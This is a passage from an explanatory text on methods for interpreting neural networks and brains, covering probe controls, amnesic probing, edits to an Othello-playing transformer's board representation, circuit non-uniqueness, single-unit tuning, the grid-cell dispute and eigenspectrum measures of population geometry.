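| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's accuracy on real tags almost matches the linear probe's, but it could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words. Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may therefore have been more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify from it.

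*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probing needs controls but objects to control tasks. Words in real language can be ambiguous, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. In a control task, a word always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This makes the control task unlike the linguistic task it is supposed to match.

Researchers still use control tasks, which Barez and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey, and now adapt them to the particular shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising a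 state's position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had picked up more than position.

Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. In their setup, a sender knows the tag of every word, and a receiver has only the hidden activity. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe, at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. Both sides then train the same probe on these tags and use its predictions to compress the next block. If the probe gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.014 bits at 99%. After each block, they retrain the probe on all the tags sent so far. The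 total is small only if the probe learns the pattern from few examples.

| Layer of ELMo | Tags | Probe accuracy | Description length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer | Real | 93.7% | 173 |
| Word layer | Random | 96.3% | 302 |
| First layer above it | Real | 97.5% | 96 |
| First layer above it | Random | 91.9% | 515 |

On the word layer, accuracy is higher for the random tags, but their description is much longer. Voita and Titov tried ten versions of the probe there. In eight of them, accuracy was misleadingly higher for the random tags, but the real tags had the shorter description in all ten. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When the probe identified types of phrase, accuracy was 86.4% for the trained network and 77.6% for the untrained one, while the descriptions took 570 and 1,081 kilobits.

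When researchers compare several models, they also need to give each probe the same inputs, the same number of examples and the same way of choosing λ. Suppose the best possible linear probe would have an R² of 0.8 on either of two models, one with 100 hidden units and the other with 512. If we fit probes without regularisation to 1,000 examples of normally distributed activity, the expected error on new inputs exceeds the minimum by a factor of

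1 + d/(n − d − 1)

where d is the number of units and n the number of examples. R² is then about 0.78 for the narrower model and 0.59 for the wider one, although both carry the variable equally well. With 10,000 examples, the two values are 0.80 and 0.79.

### Reasoning modes or task formats?

A probe can pass many of these controls and still have learned something other than the variable it is meant to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B has separate internal modes for three kinds of reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three collections, which represented deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from observations) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). The induction collection consisted of science questions. A linear probe on layer 32 of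 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

However, each kind of reasoning came from its own collection of questions, so the probe's accuracy could have come from differences between the collections rather than between kinds of reasoning. The abduction questions had two answer options and the others had four, and the collections also differed in vocabulary and subject matter. When the researchers used linear regression to remove the effects of source, number of options and response length from the hidden activity, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, no better than guessing. They concluded that the probe had detected the task format.

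The regression can't establish this by itself. Since the source of a question and its kind of reasoning always go together in this data, removing the effect of one also removes the effect of the other. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had three modes of reasoning. The experiment shows that the 100% score is no evidence for such modes, but it doesn't rule them out.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried to push the model from one mode to another by adding the difference between its average activity on two kinds of question. Five of 20 random directions worked at least as well (p = 0.286). With so few random directions, the lowest possible p-value was 0.048, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three modes, and the reasoning matched the intended mode 42.5% of the time. They treat this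 as close to the 33.3% expected by chance, but a nine-point gap over hundreds of questions is unlikely to be due to chance.

A better design would use questions that require different reasoning but share a source and format. Where that isn't possible, researchers can use the two baselines that *Excess Separability* (2026) requires: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the sets of questions. That paper looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, so it also has to compare two different sets of questions.

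### Variables that a model carries but does not use

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that hidden activity carries a variable. The main objection to probing is that the model may not use that variable to make its predictions. Network B, for example, carries x₁ − x₂ in its second hidden unit, but its readout does not use that unit.

Interventions can answer this objection. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical information from the last hidden layer of BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions that the probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

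BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
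| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the drop after removal was only 0.085, although six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general.

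The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret, because removing them meant removing 738 directions from a layer with 768 units, and removing that many random directions was almost as damaging. The results also depend on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict, as it did for the table. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any directions were removed. Removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use that information a little when the word is hidden.

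Training a new probe after each deletion is essential. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a model needs a variable, and network D is an example. D computes x₁ + x₂, and a noiseless probe for x₁ gives D's two units weights of 0.5 and 5. Deleting that direction makes the original probe useless but barely changes D's output, which becomes about 0.98x₁ + x₂. This does not show that D can do without x₁, because a new probe could still explain 49% of the variance of x₁ from the remaining activity.

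### Editing the board in a model that plays Othello

A stronger test is to change a variable to a chosen value and check whether the output changes as that value implies. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so which moves are legal depends on the whole position.

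Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. They also trained a copy on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, the copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain the result.

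Li and colleagues then probed the hidden activity for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

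Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe works if it labels each square "mine, yours or empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than by disc colour. This probe was right up to 99.6% of the time, while a linear probe for colour never got above 75%.

The two descriptions carry the same information if one knows whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black if m × t = 1 and white if m × t = −1. A linear probe can't multiply its inputs, so it can't compute the colour from units that carry m and t, just as it can't compute x₁x₂ from network A. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) replicated the finding and obtained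 good linear probes even from a single-layer model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses its representation of the board by editing that representation in the middle of a game. They adjusted the hidden activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state, and repeated the edit in each later layer so that the network could not restore the original. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal prediction as an error.

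| Edit | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that cannot occur in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Nanda and colleagues made their edits by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the hidden activity. In nearly all of a thousand cases, the predictions changed to a specific new set of moves, which damage to the network can't easily explain. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depend on its representation of the board.

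However, the board does not fully explain how the model predicts moves. Nanda and colleagues expected the correct board to appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared first. The model may have simpler methods for the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves. Edits to the board still worked there, with 0.11 errors per case, so the model may use more than one method at once.

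### Edits that leave the normal range

An edit can create activity that no real input produces, and the model's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose that, for some class of inputs, the activity of two hidden units always lies within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Two real inputs might give (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first unit's value from the first input to the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that such edits will eventually leave the normal range unless the normal activity fills a box whose sides line up with the units. They also tested three popular intervention methods on real models, and all three produced abnormal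 activity.

Abnormal activity is harmless if the rest of the network responds to it as it would to normal activity. For example, changing the second unit of network B has no effect on the output, however extreme the new value. But an edit can switch on parts of a network that are usually inactive. Suppose network A's first unit, h₁, never exceeds 4 on real inputs, and a later unit computes max(0, h₁ − 5). The later unit is 0 on every real input, but if an experimenter sets h₁ to 8, the later unit becomes 3 and can affect the output. The output might change as the experimenter predicted, but through a unit that is never active on real inputs.

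Yavuz (2026) found a practical example in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* A small language model answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected hidden units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect, so by the usual standards the selected units matter for the answer. But giving them their values from other questions about capitals barely changed the preference. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and deviations of about 0.12. Zeroing had removed a constant that the network relies on, and there was no sign that the units carried information about any particular city.

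Replacing activity with values from other real inputs is therefore a useful control, although combining values from different inputs can still produce activity outside the normal range. Grant and colleagues also trained an intervention with a penalty for abnormal activity. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made the edited activity more normal without reducing the intervention's accuracy.

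### Several causal explanations for one network

Interventions can also leave the explanation of a network underdetermined, because several incompatible explanations can pass the same causal tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three units that computed XOR.

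They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still do the task when everything else is removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with the units' activity, and found about 536 on average.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. They took these two algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold the intermediate steps of each. A match counted as perfect if changing the activity there always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even perfect agreement under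 intervention did not determine which algorithm the network used.

As the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This fits the evidence from earlier sections that adding requirements on a network's outputs further constrains its internals.

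Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They also found a set of just three connections that did the task. None of the three was indispensable, because new searches that excluded each one in turn still found a good set.

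In these tests, over 96% of the network's connections were off, far from its normal state. When Chen and colleagues switched off only the first set, the rest of the network was right 46% of the time, about as good as guessing, although it still had nearly all of the second set. Evidently, a set of connections that can do the task alone can't always do it alongside the rest of the network. The results are strong evidence against calling either set *the* mechanism for the task, but they don't show that both contribute equally in normal use.

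Yavuz's experiments change a few hidden units and keep the rest of the network running. They used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is to identify the main character, Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 hidden units and gave them the values they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate step. In 28 of 32 cases across three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the correct one. Changing random units never had this effect.

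Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer on its own. These included 13 of the 15 cases in which the model favored the correct answer only weakly, but 4 of the 13 in which it favored it strongly. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after looking at some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation. It is plausible because a small effect from almost any relevant units can reverse a weak preference, while reversing a strong one may take the combined effect of most of them.

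## Tuning of single units

A tuning curve shows what a single hidden unit responds to. A linear probe's score doesn't show this, because the probe combines all the hidden units in a layer. To measure a tuning curve, a researcher varies one property of a stimulus, holds the others fixed and records the unit's activity.

The method comes from neuroscience. By sweeping bars across an animal's field of view, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly only to bars at a particular angle. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, note that researchers have since found such neurons in every mammal they have examined. Many experiments now use gratings, which are patterns of smoothly alternating light and dark stripes. For their models of mouse visual cortex, Lima and colleagues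 set the brightness at each point (x, y) of a grating to

μ + (c/2) sin(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)

where μ is the average brightness. The other four letters are properties to vary: the contrast c, the spatial frequency f (how many stripes fit into a given distance), the orientation θ and the phase φ, which shifts the stripes sideways.

A unit's measured tuning curve can change with the values at which the other properties are fixed. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2). It responds only to x₁ above 2 when x₂ is fixed at 0, but to any positive x₁ when x₂ is fixed at 2. Lima and colleagues averaged over phase and spatial frequency to find each unit's preferred orientation, then measured its other tuning curves at that orientation.

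### Four measures

**Orientation selectivity.** Suppose a unit's responses to gratings at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° are 10, 4, 2 and 4. A simple index compares the best response with the response at right angles to it: (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. Many papers divide by the sum of the two responses instead, which gives 0.67. Global orientation selectivity uses every angle:

gOSI = |Σ R(θ) exp(2iθ)| / Σ R(θ)

The global orientation selectivity index (gOSI) represents each response R(θ) as an arrow of length R(θ) at angle 2θ. Doubling the angle makes the arrows for perpendicular orientations point in opposite directions, so equal responses cancel. Here, the arrows for 45° and 135° cancel and the other two leave 10 − 2 = 8. The responses sum to 20, so the gOSI is 8/20 = 0.4.

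Mazurek and colleagues simulated ten noisy trials per direction for a neuron with no preferred orientation. The simple index was 0.58, but the global measure stayed small. The simple index takes the largest response as the preferred one, even if it is largest only by chance.

Hidden units can have negative activity, so Lima and colleagues subtract the smallest response from every response before they calculate gOSI. The example responses become 8, 2, 0 and 2, and the gOSI rises to 0.67. A unit with responses of 100.8, 100.2, 100 and 100.2 has the same gOSI, although its activity barely changes with orientation.

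**Half-saturation contrast.** Responses usually grow with contrast and then level off. Researchers often fit them with the Naka–Rushton function, named after two physiologists who studied the retinas of fish:

R(c) = R₀ + R_max cⁿ / (cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ)

R₀ is the response at zero contrast, R_max is the largest possible increase, and n sets the steepness. C₅₀ is the contrast that produces half of that increase. If R₀ is 0, R_max is 10, n is 2 and C₅₀ is 0.2, the response is 2 at a contrast of 0.1, 5 at 0.2 and 8 at 0.4.

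A unit's **preferred spatial frequency** is the one that produces its strongest response. If a unit's responses at 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 cycles per degree are 3, 9 and 7, the best tested frequency is 0.08. A parabola through the three points, on a logarithmic frequency scale, peaks at about 0.095. Lima and colleagues also find the peak by fitting a smooth curve, but use one more flexible than a parabola.

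**Phase sensitivity.** The ratio F1/F0 measures how much a response depends on where the grating's stripes fall. F0 is the average response over all phases, and F1 is the amplitude of the best-fitting sine wave. Responses of 10, 5, 0 and 5 at four equally spaced phases give 5/5 = 1, while responses of 6, 5, 4 and 5 give 1/5 = 0.2. If the grating drifts, its phase changes with time, so *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (2023) calculates the ratio from the rise and fall of a unit's response. Neuroscientists use the ratio to separate "simple" cells, which are sensitive to phase, from "complex" cells, which are much less so.

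The ratio F1/F0 is less reliable for units that can be negative. Subtracting 4.9 from the responses 10, 5, 0 and 5 leaves F1 at 5 but reduces F0 to 0.1, so the ratio rises from 1 to 50. The next layer could add the 4.9 back, and the network's output would not change.

### What a linear probe misses

The first unit of network A responds only to x₁, so its tuning curve has a constant slope of 1 for x₁ and is flat for x₂. The first unit of network B computes x₁ + x₂, so both of its curves have a slope of 1. Yet the two networks carry the same information, and without noise a linear probe recovers both inputs perfectly from either.

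Tuning curves therefore show whether individual units keep variables separate, which a probe's score does not. This matters when editing a network, because raising the represented value of x₁ by 1 without changing x₂ requires changing one unit in A but both units in B. Tuning curves also show the form of a unit's response, such as a threshold below which the unit is silent.

### When the axes mean something

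The main weakness of tuning is that it depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate A's hidden activity by an angle α, the first unit becomes x₁ cos α + x₂ sin α. It responds only to x₁ at 0°, equally to both inputs at 45° and only to x₂ at 90°. A suitable readout can keep the network's output the same at every angle, so a rotation can create or destroy selective units without changing that output.

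The choice of axes does matter when the network applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each unit separately, because it then affects what information the network discards. Suppose a layer applies ReLU to x₁ and x₂. The inputs (1, −1) and (1, −2) both become (1, 0), so later layers cannot distinguish them. If the layer instead applies ReLU to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, the same inputs become (0, 2) and (0, 3), which remain distinct.

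A penalty on the sum of absolute activity values, which encourages sparse activity, can also favour particular axes, because rotation can change that sum. For the input (3, 0), the sum is 3 in network A and 4.24 after a rotation of 45°. For the input (3, 3), it is 6 in A and 4.24 after the rotation. The penalty therefore favours A's axes if the inputs are usually active one at a time, and the rotated axes if they usually rise and fall together. Requiring activity to be non-negative has a similar effect, because rotation can make positive values negative. A penalty on the sum of squares does not favour any axes, because rotation leaves that sum unchanged.

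The axes mean much less when a linear layer feeds directly into another layer's weights, as in most of Lima and colleagues' visual encoders. Rotating an encoder's 108 outputs and adjusting the next layer's weights to match would leave every prediction unchanged. Training might still favour some axes, which researchers could check by comparing the units' tuning with that of randomly rotated directions.

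### Grid cells in networks that track position

The most disputed claims about tuning in trained networks concern grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Grid cells appear to support path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

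Starting in 2018, several research groups reported that recurrent networks trained on path integration develop grid-like units. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) lists among its highlights that "RNNs trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". If a task and one simple constraint were enough to determine the tuning of single units, researchers could learn from such networks why the brain has grid cells.

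In these experiments, a simulated animal wanders around a square box, and the network must work out the animal's position from its velocity. Sorscher and colleagues had the network report position through artificial place cells, which were modelled on those in the hippocampus and were each most active at a particular location. When the place cells had broad, simple bumps of activity, the networks learned square lattices. When each bump also had an inhibitory surround, a ring in which activity falls below its usual level, they learned irregular patterns. When the networks' hidden activity was also non-negative, they learned hexagonal lattices. Sorscher and colleagues also found that the units in an earlier network from Banino and colleagues were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

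Their theory explains why the surround matters. Any pattern of activity over space is a sum of waves, and in a plain bump the longest waves are the strongest. If we subtract a wider bump of equal volume, the strength of waves with frequency k becomes proportional to

exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of the two bumps. For widths of 1 and 2, this is 0 at k = 0 and peaks near k = 0.96, which corresponds to a wavelength of about 6.5. The training target therefore favours patterns that repeat at about that distance. Three such waves at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice, and the theory holds that non-negative activity favours this combination.

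### Thousands of networks without grids

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued that the lattices came from the targets rather than from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, nonlinear functions, training algorithms and targets. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before and a network needed only one unit above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry to pass the test.

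Networks trained to output coordinates or plain bumps did not learn grids. Grids required a target with a surround, and they also depended on the target's exact formula. The earlier papers described the target as a difference of two Gaussian bumps, but their code used a slightly different function. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 1,086 runs with differences of Gaussians in the range where the theory allows lattices. Only one run did better than networks trained on the function in the code, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did poorly.

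The width of the target also set the spacing of the grid. The networks typically learned one grid module, whereas an animal has several. When the researchers gave the artificial place cells varied sizes and several active locations each, as real ones have, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells. Networks of this kind had predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did, but that high score had not revealed these differences.

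### The reply and what followed

Some of the original researchers replied to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues in 2022. According to the critics' 2023 paper, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, the researchers treated the criticism as a complaint about fine-tuning and argued that the theory already accounted for the critics' results. The researchers also reported that grids persist when the target's width changes, and released new code that produced lattices from plain bumps.

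Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the new code used a different architecture and produced square lattices. The lattices disappeared when they reduced dropout, which randomly silences units during training, or changed the learning rate, although the networks still tracked position well. The reply covered widths from 11 to 13 cm, but the grids were still highly sensitive to width over a range of 8 to 20 cm. Their main objection was that networks with no velocity input can learn grids from the same targets, so path integration can't be the cause.

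The evidence supports them on this point, and Sorscher and colleagues' own experiments included a network that learned hexagonal lattices without path integration. Their paper's short summary calls the surround "essential", although the highlights leave it out. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) also accepts that earlier models needed hand-crafted targets or an extra training objective, and builds a constraint on distances into the network instead. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues went further in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), concluding that grid cells in the brain probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

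Dorrell and Whittington (2026) reviewed the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They do not consider sensitivity to settings a fatal problem, since the brain could use the settings that work. They consider the inhibitory surround a more serious problem, because plain bumps fit real place cells better. But they argue that path integration contributes by aligning the models' hexagonal lattices, as in a real module. Without it, models of this kind produce lattices in two orientations about 30° apart.

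Shifted copies of one lattice make position easy to update. If a cell is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is. This arrangement is an inefficient code for position alone, because if one cell's activity doesn't distinguish two places, no other cell's activity in the module does either.

Dorrell and Whittington also calculated which codes are best when neurons are scarce and their activity can't be negative:

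| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding separation of positions that are already distinct | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Rewards mainly the separation of positions that are easy to confuse | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

With plenty of neurons, place cells are best in all four cases. Schaeffer and colleagues have since used an objective of the second kind, along with other constraints, to train networks that develop several modules. Both sides therefore have evidence that path integration can lead to grid cells, but only with the right constraints.

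The journal eLife has published Dorrell and Whittington's review with referees' comments and a provisional response. Other researchers still describe the original finding without these conditions. For example, *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) says that networks trained on path integration develop grid-like activity.

### Removing tuned units

A unit's tuning does not show how much the output depends on that unit. Removing A's first unit, which responds only to x₁, leaves an output of x₂ and an R² of 0.5. Removing B's first unit, which responds to both inputs equally, leaves no output.

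Networks that track position show something similar. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, removed different kinds of units from a trained network and found that path integration depended on band cells, whose activity forms parallel bands across the box, but not on the most grid-like units. Chu et al. (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, cut connections between groups of units and found that velocity information reaches the band cells first. In their account, however, band and grid cells then track position together. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) describes a network that tracks position with no grid cells at all.

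Brains seem to differ from these networks. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which mice became worse at path integration after a genetic change disrupted their grid cells but left other spatially tuned cells intact. Similar tuning in a brain and a network is therefore weak evidence that the cells and units serve the same function.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared how strongly units in image classifiers prefer one class of image with how much damage removing them does. In networks that recognise handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. In larger image classifiers, removing highly selective groups of units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

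But overall accuracy can hide damage to particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing a single unit can noticeably reduce accuracy on a few classes. When the researchers removed randomly rotated directions instead, the damage was less concentrated on particular classes. This is evidence that individual units are meaningful directions in these networks, although they mattered only slightly more than random directions for overall accuracy.

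The property a unit is tuned to may also matter. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites Ukita (2018), in which removing units with strong orientation tuning reduced accuracy more than removing units with weak tuning. It also describes a study in which removing units one at a time suggested that selectivity was unimportant, while removing many together suggested that it helped. Redundancy could explain the difference. If two units carry the same feature and a later unit takes the larger of their values, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both loses the feature.

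Even a clear result from removing units would apply only to the network as trained. A network may rely on its selective units even if it could have learned the task equally well without them. To test whether it could have, researchers would have to discourage selectivity during training and see whether accuracy falls.

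## Geometry of the population of units

Rotating a layer's activity changes the tuning of its units but not the distances between its activity patterns. Measures of population geometry use these distances, or the overall spread of the patterns, instead of the responses of single units. Some measures describe one model, and others compare two.

### How many dimensions the activity fills

To measure the spread, a researcher records a layer's activity for many inputs and calculates its covariance matrix, a table of each unit's variance and each pair's covariance. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances along perpendicular directions called principal components, in order from largest to smallest. The participation ratio turns the list of eigenvalues, or eigenspectrum, into an effective number of dimensions:

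PR = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is m. The ratio gets smaller as the eigenvalues become more unequal. The table gives the ratio for the four networks that compute x₁ + x₂, and the score of a linear probe for x₁ without noise.

| Network | Hidden units | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | Probe's R² for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁, x₂) | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
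| B | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | (x₁ + x₂, 0) | 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | (x₁ + x₂, 0.1(x₁ − x₂)) | 2, 0.02 | 1.02 | 1 |

For D, the participation ratio is 2.02² / (2² + 0.02²), or about 1.02, which is close to the ratio for C. D's probe score, however, equals A's. The probe's score depends only on whether x₁ can be recovered, however faint the signal, while the ratio depends on how the variance is distributed across directions, and 99% of D's variance lies in one direction.

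The participation ratio doesn't measure what information the dimensions carry. A network with one unit for x₁ + x₂ and another for an unrelated random signal of the same variance would also have a ratio of 2.

The estimated dimension also depends on the number of inputs, because n inputs can span at most n − 1 dimensions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* applied a nonlinear estimate of dimension to recordings from mouse visual cortex. The estimate was about 150 for 2,800 images, in line with the participation ratio, but about 15 for a random 32 of those images.

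### A power law in mouse visual cortex

In many large populations, the k-th eigenvalue falls roughly in proportion to k^−α. If α is 1, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and if α is 2, it is a hundredth. In a population with 1,000 dimensions, the participation ratio would be about 510 when α is 0.5, 34 when α is 1, and 2.5 when α is 2.

Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, found that α was close to 1 when awake mice looked at natural images. It stayed close to 1 after the researchers whitened the images to remove their power-law spectrum, which suggests that the spectrum of the images did not produce the result.

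They attributed the exponent to the smoothness of the code. In a smooth code, a small change in the image causes only a small change in activity. Later principal components tend to carry finer detail, so they change faster as the image changes. If variance falls too slowly from one component to the next, the later components dominate the response to tiny changes and the code is no longer smooth.

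A simple case shows where the limit lies. Suppose the stimulus is an angle, and the k-th component of the response is a wave that completes k cycles as the angle goes once around. Its average squared rate of change is proportional to k²λₖ. The total over all components is then proportional to Σk^(2−α), which is finite only if α is above 3. When stimuli vary in d ways instead of one, there are many more waves with few cycles, so the k-th component completes only about k^(1/d) of them. The sum becomes Σk^(2/d−α), and α has to be above

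1 + 2/d

This limit is 3 for stimuli that vary along one dimension, 1.25 for eight, and close to 1 for natural images, which vary in many ways. Stringer and colleagues predicted larger exponents for simpler sets of stimuli and confirmed this in further recordings. According to a seminar abstract from ENS, a university in Paris, the recordings covered over 10,000 neurons and the measured exponents lay right at the limit. On this account, the mouse's code has about as many dimensions as smoothness allows.

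Pospisil and Pillow have since disputed the single exponent. Noise makes eigenvalues hard to estimate, especially when there are more neurons than trials, and their *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) introduces new methods for estimating them. They found that two exponents fit mouse visual cortex better than one. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* gives the two exponents as about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and about 1.2 for the rest.

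The smoothness argument still holds because it concerns the later components, whose exponent of 1.2 is above 1. But the mouse exponent is no longer right at the limit, and a single fitted α will depend on the range of k. Evidence from other animals is more limited. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in macaques, from only 166 neurons, and cautions that the estimate may not have settled.

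Researchers also compare α in artificial models of the cortex with α in cortical recordings. A match is weak evidence that the model and the cortex carry the same information, because a network that carries x₁ and x₂ can have exactly the same eigenspectrum as one that carries two other variables.

### Measures that compare two models

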